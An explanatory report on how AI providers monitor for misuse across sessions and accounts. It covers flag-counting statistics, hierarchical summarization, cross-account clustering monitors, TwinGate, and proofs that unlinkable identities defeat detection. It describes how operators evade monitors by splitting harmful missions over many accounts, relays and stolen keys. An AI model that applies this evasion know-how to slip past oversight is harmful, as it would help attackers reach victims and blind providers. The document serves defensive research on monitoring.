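Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds. The same techniques could produce a medicine or a poison. Anthropic does not allege that either researcher meant harm, and it banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in work this technical, and that the safest way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

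Even among accounts that Anthropic has banned for cyber misuse, individual requests are a poor guide to how dangerous an operation is. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 and counted how many techniques it used from a standard catalogue of attack methods. GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code as part of its attack framework, scored 100. It used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out for chaining the techniques together into a largely autonomous operation.

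### Sixty sessions in a million

Harmful missions are rare, which creates another problem even for a detector with a low error rate. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, and 60 of them belong to one harmful mission structured like the library migration. Each of the 60 sessions checks one server for outdated software. The detector flags 5% of these sessions and 0.1% of all the others. These numbers are hypothetical.

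The detector produces 60 × 0.05 = 3 true flags and 999,940 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The share of flags that are correct is

3 / (3 + 1,000) ≈ 0.3%

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged session, the batch takes about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The reviewer spends nearly all of that time reading the work of customers who have done nothing wrong.

Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% still leaves about 500 false flags for 3 true ones. Raising the detection rate instead to 93.1%, the figure for Reflection AI's probe on harmful chunks, would give about 56 true flags, but about 95% of all flags would still be false. The probe also achieved that rate on activity labeled harmful, while these 60 sessions contain only routine checks. For half the flags to be correct at the original 5% detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about three legitimate sessions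 in a million.

Automatic blocking would not stop the mission either. The orchestrator would record three failed tasks, retry them with slightly different wording, and still have the results from the other 57.

A human reviewer who opened one of the three true flags would find only a routine server check. They would have little reason to act unless they could see that the other two flags came from the same account.

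## Linking the sessions of one account

In account-level monitoring, the provider evaluates all of an account's sessions together. It can group them easily because every request carries the account's credential. If the three flagged server checks came from the same account, a reviewer could open that account's other 57 sessions and would see someone looking for outdated software on 60 different servers.

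### From sessions to a score

A provider can get from a collection of sessions to a decision about an account in six steps:

1. Group the sessions by account over some period, such as a week.
2. Measure features of the group, such as how often requests arrive and which tools the sessions use.
3. Summarise each session.
4. Summarise the summaries, to describe what the account as a whole is doing.
5. Score the account, using the features, the overall summary and any flags from session-level classifiers.
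6. Send the highest-scoring accounts to a reviewer.

The provider can work out the request rate, the hours of activity and the number of sessions running at once from when requests arrive, without anyone reading the text. It has to compare the sessions' contents to find repeated instructions and recurring targets.

Suppose the same orchestrator ran the library migration in one account and the harmful server checks in another. Both accounts would send requests faster than anyone could type, keep 12 sessions open and repeat one prompt 60 times with a single name changed. Only the targets would differ. The migration sessions would all concern one company's product, while the checks would cover servers belonging to organisations with no obvious connection to each other.

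Linking sessions can also reveal why a user made a request. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request looked mundane, but the same user also wrote briefings with Claude that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who had read one of those briefings would suspect that every quote request in the account served the same purpose.

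Providers have published more about scoring and review than about the features they measure. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, runs classifiers on prompts and replies, then scores each customer's pattern of use, taking into account how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar process for biological, chemical and cyber risks. Accounts that cross a threshold may receive a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a vetted access programme, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that for accounts it considers higher-risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring systems use more context. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026)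 also allows milder responses than a ban, such as a warning or a limit on use. Providers can use such responses when the evidence is weaker, because a mistake harms the customer less.

Some requests are hard to group even into sessions. OpenAI has a separate monitor that looks for agents exceeding their users' instructions. It checks certain API requests one by one, but can't link them into a complete record of the agent's work because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can still identify the account from the credential sent with each request. If the harness re-sends the conversation each time, a provider could in principle also match requests by their shared text.

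### Summarising the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on a website. A request to click a button looks the same whether the user is testing the website or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that reduces each interaction to a single number can't tell the two apart, even if the provider collects many such numbers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with this.

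A language model first compresses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of summaries fit in one context window, so a model can read them together and write a report on overall usage, typically that of a single user. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

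The model's instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each. The tier the model assigns determines whether a person reviews the report. If the reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The citations save the reviewer from reading everything, and the random sample guards against the model having picked unrepresentative examples.

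Anthropic also told the model to flag obviously harmful activity that its list of harms didn't cover. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on the list.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the user-level reports, whose quality is harder to measure, but say the reports proved highly reliable in practice. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour the researchers found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so the method had not yet been used against a skilled operator who was deliberately splitting up a mission.

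Summaries of the 60 server checks, at 300 tokens each, would total 18,000 tokens, which is short enough for a model to read at once. If 2% of summaries omit something important, that is one or two of the 60, and the pattern would still be visible. Leaving the same detail out of every summary would be a bigger problem. For example, if each summary accurately states that the user checked a server for outdated software but omits the server's name, the user-level report can't show that the servers belong to unrelated organisations. The provider has to decide which details the summaries should keep before it knows what kind of mission it is looking for.

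### Requiring two flags

A provider can also link sessions by simply counting flags. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 5% of the 60 harmful sessions and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Suppose the provider now reviews an account only if at least two of its sessions are flagged. If an account has *n* sessions and the detector flags each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least two flags is

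1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no flags and of exactly one. For the harmful account, with *n* = 60 and *p* = 0.05, this gives

1 − 0.046 − 0.145 ≈ 0.81

For a legitimate account of the same size, with *p* = 0.001, it gives

1 − 0.9417 − 0.0566 ≈ 0.0017

The rule catches about 81% of such missions and flags about 0.17% of legitimate accounts. If the 999,940 legitimate sessions come from accounts with 60 sessions each, the rule flags about 28 of roughly 16,666 legitimate accounts. At ten minutes per flagged session, the reviewer needs about ten hours instead of 167. About 3% of the flagged accounts are harmful, whereas 0.3% of the flagged sessions were.

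Real accounts vary in size, though. A company with 6,000 legitimate sessions would get six false flags on average, and at least two about 98% of the time. The provider could allow larger accounts more flags, but then a small mission in a large account would be hard to find. If 60 of the 6,000 sessions were the harmful server checks, the expected number of flags would rise from six to about nine, but a wholly legitimate account of that size would get nine or more about 15% of the time.

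The calculation also assumes that the flags are independent, which is unlikely for sessions that share a prompt, a project and an author. Suppose that 1% of legitimate accounts do work that resembles misuse, that the detector flags 10% of their sessions, and that it never flags anyone else. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, but the false flags are now concentrated in a few accounts:

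| Flags required | Harmful missions caught, if flags are independent | Legitimate accounts flagged, if flags are independent | Legitimate accounts flagged, if 1% of accounts get all the false flags |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 95% | 971 | 166 |
| 2 | 81% | 28 | 164 |
| 3 | 58% | fewer than 1 | 158 |

Requiring a third flag almost eliminates false alarms if flags are independent, but it removes only six if they are concentrated in the same customers, who would keep coming up for review.

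Flags on the harmful sessions may also be correlated. The 60 server checks use nearly the same prompt, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the others. In the extreme case, the detector has a 5% chance of flagging all 60 sessions and otherwise flags none. The two-flag rule then catches 5% of such missions instead of 81%.

A provider could count flags with the same cause only once. This would clear many customers whose project happens to contain a suspicious phrase, but a harmful mission that repeated one prompt 60 times would also count as a single flag.

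### How well account-level detectors perform

Counting flags works only if the session-level detector flags something. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead tracks what the sessions produced. Experts first divide each type of attack into components. A language model then lists which components appear in the replies from each session, and the system merges the lists for each user. It flags the user once the merged list includes enough components of any one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated components add nothing to the list.

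On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session on its own found 44.6% of the misuse, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet, which joined sessions by user ID, found 75%. A third detector, which picked each user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, found 72%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the choice of method mattered less.

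A much smaller share of the flags would be correct in real traffic, because Isak and Dressman deliberately balanced their test set. Magnet's overall score implies that about 95% of its flags were correct in the test. If half the scenarios were harmful, it wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag nearly 600 of the 16,666 legitimate accounts in the example above, and would have a three-in-four chance of flagging the one harmful account. The test covered only phishing and incendiary devices, and Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have broken down in advance.

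Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a system that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a much smaller model they trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. When users mixed harmful prompts with many harmless ones, false positives increased significantly for every detector tested.

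Both systems rely on a stable user ID. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that monitoring sessions jointly loses its value when an operator can spread requests over new identities that the provider can't connect.

### What distinguished the most dangerous accounts

Once a provider has a list of suspicious accounts, it has to decide which to investigate first. Guru and colleagues examined which features are useful for this in a study of 832 banned accounts covering March 2025 to March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the actions in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

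Each account's risk score adds three components: who the actor appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional formulas multiply the components of risk, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Because Anthropic adds them, an account that has produced working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, which helps a provider that wants to act before there is a victim.

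The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score, at 0.27, and accounted for about 7% of the variation. The correlation for the actor's technical skill was similar, at 0.28, after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice. The median account used 16 techniques, which might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. A model can now supply many of those techniques to anyone who asks, so the number used no longer distinguishes experts from beginners.

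Investigators learned more from the kind of technique an account used. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues expect lateral movement to become a weaker sign of a dangerous actor as more actors use models inside networks they have broken into. They argue that the best sign will be orchestration, or how the actor connects the stages of an attack so that the model can carry them out with little human help.

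The study's main example is GTG-1002, the espionage group with the maximum score and an unremarkable number of techniques. It had connected standard security-testing tools to Claude Code, which ran them, interpreted the results and decided what to do next. But the study does not report how strongly orchestration correlates with risk, and autonomous orchestration is hard to count because ATT&CK has no entries for it. The argument is plausible, but one case does not show how well the signal would work across hundreds of accounts.

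Anthropic is developing ways to detect orchestration, including signs that a model is carrying out many steps or changing direction on its own. These signs are easiest to see when Claude does the coordinating. If a script on the operator's machine hands out the tasks, the provider has to infer the coordination from timing and from similarities between sessions. Orchestration is weak evidence that an account is harmful, because legitimate work such as Spotify's migrations is orchestrated too. It is more useful for ranking accounts that already look suspicious.

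The study can't show what share of harmful accounts Anthropic missed, because it includes only accounts that were caught. Anthropic could have found the 832 among 1,000 harmful accounts or among 10,000. Anthropic also notes that the 832 are only some of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because it had enough detail about them, so operators who kept each session vague are probably underrepresented. A provider could estimate the share it misses by running its own test missions from ordinary-looking accounts, although this would cover only the kinds of mission its staff thought of.

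The selection also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think actors are moving towards more dangerous work but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

### Legitimate accounts that look suspicious

Many software companies have automated build systems that test every proposed code change, and some of these systems also start a coding agent to review the change or fix a failing test. An account used this way is active at all hours, sends nearly identical instructions and produces a burst of sessions whenever programmers are busy. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

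Large migrations can also trigger content classifiers. If the old library handles passwords and the company is replacing it because of a security flaw, all 60 prompts might describe the flaw and how to test for it. The result would be false flags concentrated in one account, which a higher threshold doesn't remove. A reviewer could clear the account fairly quickly, because every session concerns the same company's code and the edits remove the flaw.

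Authorised security testers are harder to clear, because even their targets can look like an attacker's. A testing firm with 20 clients looks for weaknesses in the systems of 20 unrelated organisations, so linking its sessions makes it look more suspicious.

Some testers also use orchestrated agents. Black Lantern Security, a security-testing company, describes red-run, a framework that one of its staff built on top of Claude Code in about two weeks. The framework coordinates several agents that attack practice systems used to train security professionals. The company calls it a proof of concept that isn't meant for client work. The company also says its staff did not have to bypass Claude's safeguards, because Claude Code's standing instructions include helping with authorised security testing.

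An account running red-run would look similar to GTG-1002 to Anthropic in several ways: both use Claude Code, connected security tools, and a model that decides which agent should do what next. A reviewer might recognise the name of a well-known practice machine, but would have less evidence that the testing was legitimate if a tester used a similar framework on a client's network. Black Lantern Security itself says it would not be surprised to see such tools in real attacks.

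OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool", and has therefore expanded its vetted access programmes for security professionals. It continues to monitor vetted users, citing the risks that someone could steal a vetted account or use it for work outside the approved scope.

### When one account serves many people

An account can also belong to a business that passes on requests from people the provider has never dealt with. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to write a grant application for proposed research at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The research was on orthopoxviruses, which include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The account turned out to be a reseller relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

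The grant application came from one of those customers. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The work was explicitly about weakening the virus, and the classifiers didn't block it, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus.

A summary of this account's activity would mix the grant application with everything the other customers did. One hour of work could easily be missed among several days of unrelated requests. Joining the sessions could also make different customers' requests look like parts of one mission. If one customer asks for a login page and another for a program that sends bulk e-mail, a system like Magnet would put both on the same list, and together they would look like work on a phishing kit.

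Legitimate businesses that serve many users can help the provider tell those users apart. OpenAI lets API customers attach a safety identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole application. Microsoft offers customers a report that gives an abuse score for each user identifier they send with their requests. Both depend on customers labelling their users consistently.

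A relay that exists to conceal its customers has little reason to send such labels. The provider could try to separate the customers by language, subject or standing instructions, but it might mistake two people with similar projects for one person, or count one person with two projects twice. Closing the account stops the relay's traffic through it, but the customers can buy access elsewhere.

Some of the evidence about this relay came from how its operator set up and used the account. The operator registered the account with a randomly generated e-mail address shortly before using it, and ran it through infrastructure in the United States that hid its origin. Anthropic also traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with an account farm (a bulk supplier of accounts) that it had already banned.

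## Linking accounts that serve one operator

An operator can also spread the 60 server checks over 12 accounts, with five sessions in each. Unless the provider realises that the accounts belong together, the two-flag rule now needs two flags among five sessions. At the same 5% detection rate, the chance of that in any one account is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023

and the chance that it happens in at least one of the 12 accounts is

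1 − (1 − 0.023)¹² ≈ 0.24

The rule catches the mission about 24% of the time, compared with 81% when all 60 sessions are in one account. Even when the rule catches the mission, the reviewer sees checks on only five servers, which look much less unusual than checks on 60.

Cross-account linking, or inferring that several accounts serve the same operator, can recover some of this loss. If the provider links six of the 12 accounts and leaves the other six separate, the rule catches the mission about 52% of the time. But linking unrelated accounts makes innocent customers look suspicious. If the provider linked 100 legitimate accounts with 60 sessions each because they shared a network address, the group would almost always trigger the two-flag rule, like the company with 6,000 sessions in the earlier example.

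### Signals that join accounts

Each of the signals a provider can use to join accounts also has innocent explanations:

| Signal | What suggests one operator | How strangers come to share it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Payment | One card pays for several accounts | An agency pays for its clients' accounts, or several criminals buy the same stolen card number |
| Network | Several accounts connect from the same address | Colleagues share an office connection, and customers of a VPN share its servers |
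| Timing | Accounts start, pause or switch models together | Scheduled jobs start on the hour, and many customers try a new model on the day it comes out |
| Similar requests | Prompts, tools or targets are nearly identical | Users of the same open-source harness send the same standing instructions, and thousands of companies check for a newly announced flaw in the same week |
| Shared infrastructure | Accounts use the same proxy service or hosting | Unrelated customers rent from the same company or reseller relay |

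Matching accounts by network address can miss real links and suggest false ones. Okta notes that residential proxies send traffic through ordinary home connections, which often have no history of abuse, so blocking those addresses is risky. A provider that links accounts by address may therefore connect an operator to an unrelated household.

Even accounts that send matching attack prompts may belong to different people who downloaded the same software. Anthropic found that several unconnected attackers ran PentAGI, a publicly available framework for automated hacking, or programs derived from it.

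Chance matches are also a problem because there are so many pairs of accounts. If the million sessions in the earlier example all came from accounts with five sessions each, there would be 200,000 accounts and about 20 billion pairs. Only 66 of those pairs would join two of the operator's 12 accounts. A signal that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 20,000 false links.

Requiring two independent signals of that quality would remove practically all the false links, but signals often have a common cause. Two customers of the same relay may share a payment method, a network address and a proxy service only because they use that relay. Links can also form chains. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, a simple grouping rule puts all three together even though the first and third have nothing in common.

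### Grouping requests by content

Some researchers have tried to detect missions split across many requests by examining the requests themselves. The system that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025 assumed a stable user ID, so if one operator used 12 unlinked accounts, the system would keep 12 separate lists of suspicious prompts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, removed that assumption by grouping conversations according to their content, whichever accounts they come from. Their monitor works in four steps:

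1. An ordinary monitor reads the new request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
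4. If the request looks suspicious, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads it alongside the cluster's most suspicious earlier conversations. The model then decides whether to refuse it.

Several moderately suspicious server checks from different accounts could therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. The system also stays fast because it compares each request with cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

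To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which a coordinating model split exercises from hacking competitions among agents that each saw only an ordinary-looking piece. They hid 50 of these missions in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats, and counted a mission as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Missions caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
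| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

The cross-account monitor was better in both settings, but harmful conversations were far more common in those tests than they would be in real traffic. In the earlier example, there are more than 16,000 legitimate sessions for each harmful one. A monitor that wrongly refused 1.47% of the legitimate sessions would interrupt about 14,700 of them to find a mission of 60 sessions. The cross-account monitor's advantage also shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

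Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false positives. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They also found that the monitor caught many ordinary jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), because people who write them tend to try variations of the same prompt from different accounts.

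*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable account or network data. Grouping requests by ordinary similarity works poorly because the parts of a mission may have little in common. For example, a script that goes through every folder on a disk could be part of a ransomware program, but a request for it doesn't resemble requests for the other parts.

The researchers therefore trained an encoder, a small model that produces embeddings, on thousands of harmful tasks and their parts. Training moved the parts of each task closer to one another and to a description of the whole task, and moved harmless requests away from them. When a new request arrives, TwinGate first uses a second encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, to check whether it nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate applies the earlier decision again, so a common harmless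 request doesn't set off the detector just because many people send it. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if the trained encoder places it close enough to any earlier request.

The dataset contained 3.62 million requests, including 604,000 unrelated requests and the parts of about 8,700 harmful tasks and 250,000 harmless tasks that the researchers had split up. No harmful task appeared in both training and testing. TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, which could still mean up to 2,000 wrongful blocks per million.

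A block does not take back answers the operator already has. In one set of tests, TwinGate first intervened at part 2.65 of a task on average, after the operator had received one or two answers. When the researchers required three similar earlier requests instead of one before TwinGate could intervene, the share of tasks caught fell from 77% to 51%.

Memory also limits how far back TwinGate can look. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about 6 million past requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at the 1,000 requests per second used in a stress test. TwinGate can merge similar entries to save space, and it still performed well when it stored only a quarter as many entries as there were requests. A provider can also buy more memory, but to track a mission that lasts months, it would have to keep information about everyone's requests for months, which would reduce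 everyone's privacy.

### Two worlds with the same records

Similar content can't show whether the people asking are working together. Sun and colleagues examine this problem in their August 2026 paper on unlinkable identities, which has the same lead author as *TwinGate*. They distinguish two ways of grouping requests:

- A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example through an account, a network address or the timing.
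- An access coalition is whoever actually receives and can combine the answers.

The operator with 12 unconnected accounts is one access coalition spread over 12 linkable groups. When a reseller relay serves a dozen unrelated customers through one account, that single linkable group contains a dozen access coalitions.

Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, A, B and C. Three accounts that the provider can't connect each ask for one of them, and nobody requests anything else that would help with the task. In one case, a single operator controls all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who never share anything. The text, account details, network addresses, timing and order of the requests are the same in both cases.

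Any rule for allowing or blocking requests gives the same results in both worlds, even if it uses the full history, unlimited computing power and random numbers, as long as the random numbers are the same in both worlds. When the request for A arrives, the provider has the same information in each world, so the rule gives the same result. That result becomes part of the history, so the history is still identical when the request for B arrives, and the rule again gives the same result. The same reasoning applies to C and any requests in between.

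The provider ends up with the same records whether one operator or three strangers sent the three requests. If the rule allowed all three, the single operator has completed the task, while each stranger has only one answer. The provider therefore can't tell from its records whether anyone combined the answers, or how often the rule lets such tasks succeed. Blocking every request would prevent the harm, but the provider still wouldn't know whether the three came from one operator.

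Better classifiers don't solve this. Scores, embeddings, the model's replies and the activations that probes read are all computed from the requests, so they are the same whether the requests come from one operator or from several independent customers. The 60 server checks, for example, could come from one operator with 12 accounts or from 12 contractors who each look after five clients.

The argument applies only after the provider has used all the evidence it has for linking accounts. An operator who pays for all 12 accounts with one card has left evidence that 12 strangers probably would not leave. The argument therefore shows what a provider can't do against an operator who leaves no such evidence. It doesn't show how many operators are that careful.

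### The price of blocking without knowing

A provider can still block requests without knowing who combines the answers, but it will also block harmless ones. Suppose that, alongside the attack, ordinary customers make 40 requests for A, 25 for B and 10 for C, and the provider can't tell any of them from the operator's. To be certain of stopping the task while blocking as few harmless requests as possible, the provider must block all 11 requests for C, 10 of which are harmless. If it instead blocks all 11 with a probability of one half, it stops the task half the time and blocks five harmless requests on average.

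Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than this when the attacker makes one attempt at each answer. The lowest achievable rate of attack success is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *B* is the expected number of harmless requests blocked. For a single task, *D* is the number of harmless requests for the answer that is cheapest to block, which is 10 in this example. For several tasks, *D* is the sum of these numbers.

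The provider can block fewer harmless requests if it can recognise its ordinary customers. If the harmless requests for C come from long-standing accounts and the attacker's comes from a new one, the provider can block C only for new accounts. In the researchers' data, stopping every task required blocking 17.54% of harmless requests for the same capabilities when all the accounts were new, but only about 0.8% when the harmless requests came from stable, recognisable groups. This approach also blocks legitimate new customers from using C, and it works only if most ordinary customers are not new.

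### Ten policies and 91 tasks

To test these limits, Sun and colleagues created programming tasks with a prohibited overall purpose and ran them only in an isolated environment. For each task, a commercial model had to refuse the whole but answer every part when asked for it separately, and a weaker local model had to be unable to do the task alone. The main dataset has 91 tasks, which together need 365 separate pieces of functionality.

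For each piece, the researchers generated harmless requests for the same thing, varying the language, setting and style. They kept a request only if the resulting code passed the same tests as the code from the harmful task, which left 11,393 requests. They also rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning how the attack prompts were worded.

An acceptable policy could wrongly block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers compared ten policies, ranging from no defence to a privileged one given the exact functionality each request would provide. The others included a classifier for single requests, a model that judged a running summary, TwinGate, and a version of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' clustering monitor.

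None was adequate. In the main evaluation, the best realistic policy within both limits stopped only 2.4% of attacks. Several others stayed within the limits by blocking almost nothing. The privileged policy stopped every attack when it pooled all customers' requests, but it wrongly blocked 22.34% of the matched ones. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it stopped no attacks. An idealised policy that also knew who combined the answers would stop every attack and wrongly block nothing.

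Five of eight scoring methods distinguished requests for relevant functionality from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. But once the researchers removed a phrase that appeared only in the harmless prompts, the AUC for distinguishing the attacker's requests from matched benign ones was between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. When the simulated attacker could try again after a block, even defences that had done well in easier versions of the test failed almost completely.

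The experiment may be harder on detectors than real traffic is. The researchers rotated the attacker's role to remove clues that a careless operator might leave in the wording, and nobody knows what proportion of real requests for these capabilities is harmless. The comparison also disadvantages the two cross-account systems. The clustering monitor's judge had only 2 billion parameters, and the researchers did not retrain TwinGate for programming tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the best version of either system would perform, but they support the main argument that recognising a capability doesn't reveal who will combine the answers.

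To escape the limit, a provider needs information that doesn't come from the requests, or some control over what happens to the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest several possibilities:

- Reliable identity links, reputation, payment or rate limits could make each new identity costly.
- Trusted evidence about who receives the answers, or what happens afterwards, could reveal that someone is combining them.
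- Limited permissions, restricted tools and isolated environments could reduce what an operator can do with the answers.

For the server checks, a provider could require proof that each server's owner had agreed to the scan. That would stop the mission without linking accounts, but it would add work for every legitimate tester. A provider could also run agents only on its own machines, where it could see some of what they do with the results. An operator could still copy the results and combine them elsewhere.

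### Why distillation networks stand out

Anthropic has linked thousands of accounts to named companies, in cases of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The company's September report adds larger campaigns and other developers:

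| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Rough average per account per day |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | Nearly 3 million a day at the peak | 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | More than 3 million in ten days | 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 6 |

Linking was necessary because an account that averages six or 13 requests a day is not unusually busy. A limit on each account's volume would probably have missed most of the Xiaomi and Moonshot accounts.

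In the February cases, Anthropic linked accounts using network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic traced some of these accounts to individual researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

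Distillation leaves so much evidence because a developer that wants to train a model on Claude's reasoning has to collect many examples of it, often by giving similar instructions each time. Alibaba's system added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges from this campaign. If it had examined only one in every thousand, it would still have had about 151,000 examples, but at that rate it would have a 94% chance of seeing none of the 60 server checks.

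An operator with a small mission also doesn't need to repeat a distinctive prompt thousands of times, and may have no public staff profiles or product plans that a provider could compare with the traffic. Success against distillation is therefore good evidence that a provider can find large, repetitive networks, but weak evidence that it can find 12 accounts with five sessions each.

Finding a network of accounts is easier than establishing whom it serves, even in the large cases. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would have been a mistake to attribute everything in the pool to Alibaba. Anthropic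 expressed high confidence in its February attributions but published no estimate of how often its methods link the wrong accounts.

Linking accounts by timing alone could have caused similar mistakes. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many accounts switching at once suggests central control, but ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models.

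Accounts correctly linked to one operator can still carry requests made for unrelated purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and saving at least part of the exchanges for training. One customer was analysing camera footage to track a particular person, and another was building an internal system for a state-owned company. Linking the accounts to Moonshot was right because they all served its distillation effort, but the requests came from people with separate aims, as they do in a relay's account.

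### Stolen keys

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the account contains both the owner's activity and the attacker's. In spring 2026, a politically motivated French-speaking hacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign lasted a month and ran entirely on stolen keys that their owners had accidentally exposed. The hacker rotated among several keys, which mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had gained internal access to at least 14.

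In a case like this, account-level monitoring wrongly groups the attacker's sessions with those of an innocent customer, and also splits the attacker's sessions among several customers. If the account's owner is a large company, a few extra flags may not stand out. If the provider does notice them, it may suspect the owner.

Linking the accounts can add a third mistake. Suppose the provider notices the same unusual attack prompts in two companies' accounts and joins the accounts. It has correctly found one attacker, but it has also merged two unrelated businesses. It would be better to link only the attacker's sessions. A change of network address, harness or working hours could help identify them, although a company might show the same changes after hiring a contractor or adopting a new harness. The account owner can often settle the question because it knows, or can find out, whether its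 own staff sent the requests.

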